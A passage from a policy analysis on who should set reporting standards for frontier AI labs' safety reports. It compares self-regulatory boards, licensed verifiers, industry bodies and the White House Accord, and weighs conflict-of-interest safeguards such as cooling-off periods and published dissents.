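Accounting gives this answer some support. FASB gets most of its money from a fee that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes listed companies pay. It would fail the test that Nguyen and colleagues propose, yet no single company can cut off its funding. Whether a payer can stop paying may matter more than which industry the money comes from. But FASB has thousands of payers, and a handful of AI companies could lobby together for a lower levy much more easily.

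The accounting model's main weakness is that it depends on a regulator's authority. American companies follow FASB because the SEC makes them. In Gadinis's history, the international accounting club reformed itself because the SEC withheld recognition. No American agency has comparable power over a future AI board. Kahn quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who responded to Hassabis's plan by calling for a precise roadmap from voluntary to mandatory rules. A board without government backing would need one even more.

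Gadinis might answer that the labs have said they want rules and fear the regulator, so they have a reason to support a board that politicians don't control. That reason could be enough to start a board, but it wouldn't keep a developer's support after the first rule that seriously hurt that developer.

Giving a private body power over the labs also has a drawback. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) recounts how the SEC's role in the securities industry grew. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. In 1975, after the exchanges' self-regulation fell short, Congress expanded the SEC's power to approve and change their rules.

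Courts are also pushing for closer public supervision. In the 2024 appeal *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, judges found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the case. The more a private body can punish companies, the more closely the Constitution requires public officials to supervise it. Since those officials now mostly answer to the president, Gadinis's objection has some force even against Thomas's protected board. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules, require it to give reasons and let courts settle disputes. This would help, but a technique for elicitation could easily become obsolete before a lawsuit over the rule on it ended.

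Frazier would split the work among several private bodies, each overseen by an agency that already has expertise in its field. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a biology body to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a common minimum. The government would keep the power to impose fines, suspensions and bans.

He also notes that publishing technical guidance raises fewer constitutional problems than compelling evidence or blocking a release, which favours a standard setter that only publishes guidance. But splitting it by type of risk seems like a mistake for reporting rules. A developer has to explain its elicitation in both the biology and the cybersecurity chapters of a report, and two rulebooks would make the chapters harder to compare. Two bodies would also each need their own experts, who are scarce.

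### Licensed verifiers

Other plans would have the government license private organisations to check the labs. Dean Ball proposes one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would write their own safety standards, certify developers against them and audit each certified developer once a year. The commission would include officials from agencies such as NIST as well as outsiders appointed by Congress and the president.

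Developers could choose which body to use, and they could refuse access by not joining at all. Those that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse their models, but would lose it if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

Ball leaves the private bodies largely free to organise themselves and says little about how they would choose their boards. He expects some of their staff to come from labs, and suggests that the law could make these people sell their shares, keep those with recent lab experience off the boards, and cap the proportion of staff with an industry background.

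He also answers the worry that developers would flock to the most lenient body. If the commission revoked a body's licence for negligence, every developer that body had certified would lose its legal protection at once, so a careful lab would have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. This deterrent should work best after a visible failure. A rule that lets developers omit awkward test results might never cause one, and the commission might never look into it.

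The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, who also wants to write CAISI into law, introduced it in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill is in committee. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), an under secretary would license and oversee the verifiers.

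The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, with redactions allowed for trade secrets and security. These requirements don't specify how to measure a capability or how much to disclose about elicitation.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the verifiers would judge whether each very large developer has an adequate framework for reducing catastrophic risk. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, describes this as a single public standard that competing verifiers would each apply in their own way. According to PRIA, a site that summarises legislation, the verifiers would face conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office would monitor whether there are enough verifiers.

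A licence shows that the government considers a verifier competent and independent, but it doesn't define "adequate". One verifier might accept a week of elicitation through clever prompts, while another insists on extra training to remove the model's refusals. Both could declare their clients' safety frameworks adequate, but readers would be wrong to treat the two verdicts as equivalent.

Somebody has to settle such differences. If each verifier settles them, several organisations write the criteria and their clients have some choice among them. If the under secretary does so through licence conditions, a political appointee becomes the standard setter. In either case, the people working out the details would probably come from the same small pool as everyone else's staff, so expertise capture remains a problem.

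Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, replies that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so trying to write perfect rules and freeze them won't work. He is probably right about testing methods, because competing verifiers might find a better way to elicit a capability than a committee would. But readers can compare reports only if they contain the same kinds of information. A standard could require every developer to disclose how long its testers spent on elicitation and which techniques they used, without prescribing the techniques.

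The American advocacy group ARI would delegate less. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* distinguishes whether a developer follows its own safety framework from whether the framework is good enough, two questions that the FRONTIER Act's supporters tend to conflate. ARI would eventually let private verifiers help with the first question but would reserve the second for the government because the answer shapes future rules. Developers could give input on the standards, but a regulator would write them.

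ARI also thinks there is no healthy market in verifiers yet, so government examiners would do all the checking at first. In the final phase, a developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. The assigned verifier would have little reason to please the developer, which is useful no matter who writes the criteria. But the regulator ARI proposes would be as open to political pressure as any other.

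### Two possible hosts

A new standard setter might be able to build on existing work by the Frontier Model Forum, which describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Representatives of the member companies govern it. Its first executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, but much of its technical knowledge comes from its members' staff. It has published reports on testing for dangerous capabilities and on outside assessments, and its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities under an agreement.

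The Forum could probably produce a competent first draft of a reporting standard within months, but this would be the clearest case of the companies writing the rules for their own reports. Replacing its board with an independent one would help, but the companies could still cut its funding or leave. Its members also do not cover the whole industry, since xAI was not among those six.

The Forum's nearest equivalent in accounting is an association of finance executives, which comments on FASB's drafts and collects its members' experience. In that role, the Forum could usefully tell a standard setter which disclosures would really help an attacker and how much work a rule would cause, as long as somebody else decided how to use that information.

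AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is further from the labs. Miles Brundage founded it after seven years at OpenAI, which he left in October 2024. It works on what the standards for AI audits should be but doesn't want to carry out audits itself (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). That is a good start for a standard setter, because it would have no audit clients to please.

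Brundage and more than 30 co-authors have also proposed a scale of "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 resembles current practice, with some outside testing and limited access, and Level 4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty. A reporting rule could require each safety report to state its level, so readers would know how much of the report an outsider had been able to check.

AVERI is small, though. At its launch in January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years. The full amount is about $460,000 per person per year for all costs, less than half of what Thomas would pay an engineer. Brundage hopes to fill gaps in expertise by building audit teams from people with different backgrounds, such as accountants, security testers, academics and staff of safety non-profits. A standard setter could hire in the same way.

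AVERI's funding would need further scrutiny. It accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers if they are not executives, whereas METR refuses donations from current employees. Brundage says these donors know "where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may be true, but an employee donor's motives are difficult to judge from outside. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and writes its own standards. AVERI also campaigns for audits, so it might favour reporting rules that create more work for auditors.

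Some of the people behind these plans are connected. Fathom has funded AVERI, and Ball held fellowships at both Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation when he wrote his paper. These ties don't count against their arguments, but they make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among people without such ties would be.

Neither organisation has trustees who could appoint a standard-setting board independently of its funders, and no law requires developers to follow what either one publishes. AVERI would be easier to convert into a standard setter, mainly because it has less to undo.

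### The White House Accord

While Congress considered the FRONTIER Act, the White House chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the accord as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes a one-page document that commits each company to adopt internal controls, set up an internal team to check them, hire an independent external auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

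Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the Accord raised questions about enforcement even before its release. In Crowell & Moring's summary, the four commitments include no criteria for the audit, no test of an auditor's independence, no requirement to publish the results and no penalty for a bad result. According to the Accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

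Its one sentence about standards says that the signatories will "meet regularly to establish standards". Read literally, this makes the six companies the standard setter. They would appoint themselves, use their own staff and control access to their own models. Crowell & Moring mentions no seat for anyone else, but warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of AI development. Thomas's design includes an antitrust exception for this reason.

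Administration officials and the companies set deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA, the minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for forming internal teams and hiring auditors. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. The companies also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January. The White House statement does not name anyone outside the companies who will write the standards.

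The government has its own framework for testing frontier models, which is also voluntary. The White House finalised it in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so auditors would have had trouble borrowing criteria from it. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. It has been instructed to consult consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and the AI companies.

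## Staffing rules that could protect an expert board

Any organization that writes the rules for safety reports will probably need some people who have worked at labs, but it can set conditions on how they join, vote and leave. Accounting boards already use several of the safeguards below, but few studies test any of them separately.

| Safeguard | Works mainly against | Does little about |
| --- | --- | --- |
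| Full severance | An employer's hold over someone it still pays or has promised to take back | Habits of thought, hopes of a new job |
| Sale of shares | A financial stake in the rules | Habits of thought, hopes of a new job |
| Recusal | Ties to one company, in decisions about that company | Rules that cover every company |
| Cooling-off period before joining | Loyalty and habits from the last job | Dependence on labs for information |
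| Cooling-off period after leaving | The prospect of a job at a lab | Habits of thought |
| Secondees without votes | Dependence on labs for information | The secondees' influence over drafts |
| Seats for report users | A shared industry outlook | Gaps in technical knowledge |
| Published dissents | Bias that outsiders can't see | Bias that every member shares |
| In-house training | Dependence on labs for skilled people | Dependence on labs for internal records |

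### Severance and shares

The IASB's constitution (IFRS Foundation, 2021) requires full-time members to give up their old jobs and bars them from any position with economic incentives that might call their independence into question. That would presumably cover a paid seat on a company's advisory council. Up to three of the fourteen members may work part-time and keep other jobs if they can show that they are independent enough.

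Requiring board members to sever ties with their employers deters some good candidates, who would serve for two years but won't resign to do so. The benefits are hard to measure because every full-time FASB member since 1973 has served under this requirement. When researchers find no clear bias among former auditors, the requirement may be the reason, or the auditors might have behaved well without it. For lab staff, it should also end consulting contracts, informal promises of rehiring and any agreement not to criticise the company.

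FASB's parent foundation goes further by examining what members own. Lugo reports in *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress* that finalists may have to list all their holdings and sell any that could look like a conflict before their first day. The foundation steers members towards broad, diversified funds. The IASB generally relies on disclosure and recusal instead.

An AI standard setter should copy FASB here, but lab shares are harder to deal with than a portfolio of listed stocks. Some are unvested, meaning that an employee would normally lose them if she resigned to join the board. If the lab let her keep them as a favour, it would in effect be paying a member of the board that regulates it, so the board should forbid that. The board could compensate her itself, but it might not be able to afford to.

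Vested shares in a private lab are also a problem, because a recruit may need the lab's permission to sell them or have to wait until it organises a sale. That would give the lab some control over who can join the board. A foundation could get around this by buying the shares at a price fixed before she starts, so that she gains nothing if they rise later. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages her assets without telling her what he does, is less useful while she knows the shares can't be sold.

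Diversified funds aren't perfectly neutral, since a broad American fund holds a lot of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. But one reporting rule would barely change the value of the whole fund, so this conflict seems tolerable.

### Why recusal fails for general rules

Suppose an overseer has four experts on frontier models, each from a different lab. When it inspects one of those labs, that lab's former employee steps aside and the other three do the work. But when it votes on how all labs must report elicitation, every expert has a former employer with a stake in the result. Recusal then can't remove the conflicts of interest without also removing the expertise the overseer needs for the vote.

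The board could require a member to recuse herself only from rules that affect her former employer much more than its competitors. Someone would then have to identify those rules, and the member may be the only person who knows which ones they are.

Voting rules can make matters worse. IFRS Foundation (2026) proposed in August that a standard should need a simple majority plus one vote, with an abstention always counting as a vote against. On a seven-member board, that means five votes. If three lab alumni stepped aside from a decision and the board treated this as abstaining, the four remaining members couldn't pass the standard even unanimously. If the board counted only those four, a majority plus one would be all of them, so each would have a veto.

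Recusal is still useful when the board decides something about one company, such as a request for an exemption or a complaint about a particular report. Under the IFRS Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest Policy Including Register* (2010), a conflicted trustee may not vote, and the chair of the meeting decides whether the trustee may take part in the discussion. The minutes record the conflict, how the meeting handled it and whether the trustee will benefit from the decision. A similar process applies to IASB members. The policy lets only trustees and senior executives see the register of interests, but an AI standard setter would do better to publish its register.

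### Cooling-off periods before joining

The SEC's accountants were most lenient towards their old firms' clients in their first three to five years at the agency. Kubic and colleagues point out that the usual limits on new officials are shorter than that and mainly cover direct dealings with a former employer. Academic accountants have a stricter rule. The American Accounting Association bars people from reviewing work from their former institution for five years, according to the McCombs School of Business.

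A standard setter could ask lab staff to spend two or three years away from labs before joining its board. They should keep testing models during that time so that their knowledge of elicitation stays reasonably current.

### Cooling-off periods after leaving

The best evidence on exit rules comes from *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023). American federal officials whose base pay reaches a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their old agency on behalf of anyone else for a year after they leave. They can still take a job in the industry and advise colleagues behind the scenes. The researchers searched federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021 for people who kept their pay just under the threshold.

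They found unusual clusters of staff just below the pay threshold at 33 agencies. At those agencies, about half of the staff responded to the rule, giving up 7.4% of their potential pay on average. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. This timing makes it unlikely that the clusters were an accident of the pay scale.

Once the rule covered the SEC, its attorneys above the threshold also brought more enforcement actions. This suggests the prospect of a job had made some of them lenient, and that even a mild restriction helped.

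A 2007 law imposed a one-year limit on congressional staff who earned at least 75% of a member of Congress's salary. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff sorted themselves into salaries below that threshold. A standard setter can avoid this problem by applying its rule to every board member and senior employee, whatever their pay.

Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, found more mixed results using data on American electricity prices from 1960 to 1996. If regulators had been favoring utilities that might later hire them, prices should have fallen when a state restricted the jobs regulators could take after leaving office. Industrial prices did fall relative to their trend, but only for about three years, and household and commercial prices showed no effect. Law and Long think that regulators eventually had to let utilities recover their costs, which left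 little room for a lasting change. A standard setter has more discretion, because no cost figure determines how much a lab should disclose.

*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Brancaccio and Kang found that limits on officials' later jobs led to simpler municipal bonds. Bond issuance is perhaps the closest parallel to writing a standard, because the officials helped decide the terms of a document and the underwriters gained from complexity.

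### Do cooling-off rules put able people off?

Fisman and colleagues studied candidates for American state legislatures from 1968 to 2022, comparing states that had adopted such laws with states that adopted them later or never. As intended, the laws reduced the chance that a former member registered as a lobbyist within a year by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%. But entry by new candidates fell by about 15%, and incumbents became more likely to run again.

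Entry fell most among independents and moderates. Fisman and colleagues explain this with a model in which people with strong ideologies want office regardless of what they can earn later, so a restriction mainly deters everyone else. A restriction could have a similar effect on an AI board, because the people who would accept the job on any terms may be those with the firmest views about AI, in either direction.

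Evidence conflicts on whether revolving-door laws lower the ability of people in office. Fisman and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether the laws deter well-qualified people. There was reason to expect that they would, because legislators who later became lobbyists were more likely to have an advanced degree. Fisman and colleagues also cite Gamalerio and Trombetta, who found that restrictions in Italian local government raised politicians' level of education. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found less expertise among commissioners in states with such laws. That finding should worry a standard setter most, since utility commissioners do fairly technical work.

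Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that changing the federal limit on contacting one's old agency would have a tiny overall effect on recruitment. In their model, extending the limit from one year to two would reduce the supply of staff by 0.13% and leniency by 0.5%, while removing it would increase them by 0.2% and 1.7%. These figures aren't very stable. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarized the study six months earlier, says that doubling the limit would reduce leniency by 2%. A rule against joining a lab at all would presumably deter more people.

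*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) identifies another cost of restricting later jobs. Some regulators accept low pay because they expect a good industry job afterwards, so closing off that job means paying them more. The paper favours conditional restrictions that don't end a skilled regulator's career prospects. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also argues that limits should depend on the agency and the new role. A standard setter could bar former members from lobbying or preparing safety reports for a lab, but let them do research there. This would deter fewer candidates than a full ban, though a lab could still use a research job to reward a member who had favoured it.

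### Illustration: paying for the wait

Suppose a member serves for *T* years and then has to wait *c* years before joining a lab. During the wait she earns *A* instead of the lab salary *L*. To make up for it, the board has to add this much to her pay for each year of service:

extra annual pay = *c*(*L* − *A*) / *T*

With *L* = $1,000,000, *A* = $250,000, *c* = 1 and *T* = 5, the extra pay is $150,000 a year per member. For seven members, that is about $1 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a technical staff. A two-year wait would double the extra pay. A single seven-year term, like the one the next FASB chair will serve, would reduce it to about $107,000 a year per member.

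The formula counts only the income she loses during the cooling-off period. If the board paid her $500,000 a year, she would also give up $2.5 million over her five years of service, more than three times the $750,000 she loses by waiting. Low pay on the board may therefore deter more people than the cooling-off period does.

Paying the $750,000 in instalments during the wait would probably be better. The board could stop paying if she joined a lab early, and she would have less need of a lab's favours.

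### Secondees without votes

Secondees know how labs currently test models. But taking away their votes doesn't help much if they write the text that others vote on, as they could under Thomas's plan. It would be safer for salaried staff to draft the text and for secondees to answer questions in signed memos that the board publishes. Other labs and outside evaluators could then correct any errors in them. Some secondees would be less frank in public, and a few facts about dangerous capabilities would have to stay confidential.

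The IASB also uses people with outside ties on its Interpretations Committee, which deals with how to apply existing standards. The committee's fourteen members may have links to firms, but they must vote on their own views. An interpretation fails if more than four members oppose it, and the IASB must approve the final text. An AI standard setter could have current lab employees sit on a similar committee and propose answers to practical questions, such as whether a certain kind of additional training triggers a new report. This would give them a formal role without control over the standard itself.

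### Illustration: seven similar members or a mixed board

An expert who decides alone is useful only if her knowledge outweighs her bias. A board can reduce some errors by combining its members' judgements, but this does not reduce a bias they all share.

Suppose again that the right threshold for a new safety report lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Each member misses it by a shared bias *b* plus an independent error of her own, with variance σ². If the board averages *n* judgements, then

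expected squared error = *b*² + σ²/*n*

If lab alumni have *b* = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, one of them has an expected squared error of 0.080 and a board of seven has 0.046. A board of a thousand would still have 0.040, because adding members reduces only the second term.

By comparison, a board might have three lab alumni, two people from outside evaluators who want reports slightly too often (a bias of −0.1), and two statisticians with no bias. Its average bias would be 0.4/7, or about 0.057. All these numbers are invented.

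| Board of seven | From average bias | From individual errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All from labs | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.046 |
| Mixed | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Mixed, with less accurate outsiders (σ = 0.3) | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Mixed, but the evaluators lean the labs' way (+0.1) | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

The mixed board does much better even if its outsiders know less. By this formula, their σ would have to reach 0.7 before the all-lab board did as well. But the formula overstates how well outsiders who know nothing would do, because they would all guess near the middle and their errors wouldn't be independent. The last row shows why it matters to check where the evaluators worked before.

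Real boards vote instead of averaging their members' views, and a majority vote tends to settle near the view of the middle member. Ignoring individual errors, the middle member of the mixed board has no bias. If a fourth lab alumnus replaces one statistician, the middle member's bias rises to 0.2. Lab alumni should therefore hold fewer than half of the seats. Even then, outsiders may defer to them in technical discussions and stop forming independent views.

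### Seats for people who read the reports

Readers of safety reports include insurers, security agencies, outside researchers and companies that build on the models. They have a reason to ask for comparable results even when producing them is inconvenient for the labs. But some readers, such as a software company that buys most of its AI from one developer, also depend on the labs.

The IASB's trustees must seek a mix of backgrounds, and in August 2026 they admitted that this would be harder on the smaller boards they are planning, which they expect to have ten members instead of fourteen. A seven-member AI board would have even less room. It would need people who know about elicitation, biology, security and statistics, so it could probably give report users two seats at most.

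Counting seats isn't enough to protect an expert board, as Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed in *Lawfare Daily*. Kat Duffy, one of Nguyen's co-authors, pointed out that a public governor from a state that relies heavily on one industry may well vote with that industry. The appointing body should therefore examine each candidate's funding and stated opinions, even for a seat reserved for the public.

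### Dissents and private meetings

The IASB publishes the opinions of members who voted against a standard along with the standard itself. An AI board could do the same, so that a member who thinks a disclosure rule is too weak can explain what it lets developers leave out. Published dissents would also help outsiders check whether members who used to work at AI labs keep voting in line with their former employers' comment letters. Researchers have studied FASB this way.

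According to *Saying No in Standard Setting*, more than half of the 163 accounting standards FASB issued between 1973 and 2007 passed with dissenting votes. A board can reach that rate without being deeply divided. If each of seven members independently votes against 12% of standards, roughly the rate in Chakravarthy's data, about 59% of standards will have at least one dissent (1 − 0.88⁷).

Publishing votes also lets labs see who opposed them. A member who wants a lab job may find it easier to vote for a strict rule if the vote is secret. Publication still seems right on balance, especially with a cooling-off period that makes the labs' goodwill less valuable to members.

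The IASB also bars members from discussing technical matters privately in a group large enough to block a standard. Under the current rules, three of ten members could block one, so no more than two can meet privately. A similar limit would keep three lab alumni on an AI board from settling their position before the public meeting.

### Training and a profession of evaluators

In-house training reduces a standard setter's need for former lab employees. A biologist or security tester could learn elicitation by practising on models that anyone can download, then work beside an outside evaluator on an unreleased one. These staff would still pick up their trainers' habits, and they would be attractive to the labs. In the *Lawfare Daily* discussion, Vinh Nguyen complained that labs hire the competent auditors and then ask why there are no competent outside auditors.

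To help turn evaluation into a profession, Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships for service, which pay for someone's education in return for a period of public work. Intelligence agencies already use these scholarships to compete with private employers. Elham Tabassi thinks evaluation could also become a profitable business, which would give evaluators somewhere to work besides labs and charities.

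Thomas proposes that developers appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the self-regulatory organisation to sign off on evaluations. The licence would make them personally accountable. They could also take it to another employer, so they would have less to fear from being fired for refusing to sign a misleading result.

A licensing exam needs agreed methods to test, and these hardly exist yet. Tabassi described AI evaluators as having to build the ruler and use it at the same time. If the exam were based on the labs' methods, it would also spread the labs' habits to everyone who took it. For now, it would make more sense for a licence to cover only conduct, with penalties for leaking secrets or hiding a conflict of interest.

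Nguyen and colleagues give no timetable. For a rough estimate, suppose a scholarship programme takes a year to set up and then admits 40 master's students a year to a two-year course. Assume that 30 from each class go into independent evaluation and count as experienced after two years of work. A standard setter with seven members and 30 technical staff needs 37 such people. How soon the programme could supply them depends heavily on how many evaluators leave for labs each year.

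| Share leaving each year | Experienced evaluators after 5 years | When the pool reaches 37 | Largest possible pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 24 | Year 6 | 243 |
| 20% | 19 | Year 7 | 96 |
| 40% | 11 | Never | 27 |

If 40% left each year, the programme would have to double its intake to reach a pool of 37 by year 7. Cutting departures to 20% would reach the same size without extra scholarships, and the pool could eventually grow much larger. Stable, well-paid jobs may therefore matter more than scholarships. A service requirement would help while it lasted.

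The estimate of six or seven years is optimistic because it assumes that every graduate would work for the standard setter and none for METR or the government institutes. Graduates with two years' experience would also be too junior for most board seats, which probably require ten years or more. Retraining people in mid-career is faster. UK AISI assembled more than 100 technical staff in about two years, though partly by hiring from labs.

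### What a new board could do first

A body that had to start within months could use its founding documents to require members to cut ties with their former employers, create a public register of interests and provide for published dissents. It could also reserve seats for report users and ask secondees for signed memos. Members could sell listed shares almost immediately, but might have to wait for the company's next organised sale to sell private shares. Until they have sold them, they should advise without voting.

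A rule against joining a lab after serving on the board may need legislation. California, where most leading American labs have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from taking a new job. A private standard setter that wrote such a rule into its contracts might not be able to enforce it in court.

The trustees should take office before the board, under similar conditions, because they will judge everyone else's conflicts of interest. The SEC Historical Society describes a foundation for FASB with 14 to 18 trustees, most of whom must have no association with public accounting firms. An AI foundation could require that most of its trustees have no association with labs.

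A long gap between leaving a lab and joining the board will be hard to require at first, because few people with lab experience have been away for several years. The first board will probably include some recent lab staff, who could serve short terms and write rules with expiry dates, so that their assumptions don't become permanent. Nguyen and colleagues similarly want any new body to admit that its early evaluations are provisional and to revise its methods regularly.

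Short terms make a cooling-off period more expensive. With a two-year term and a one-year wait, the extra pay in the illustration rises from $150,000 to $375,000 a year. Paying that much to two or three founding members is still affordable, and would probably cost less than ten years of trying to undo their first standard.
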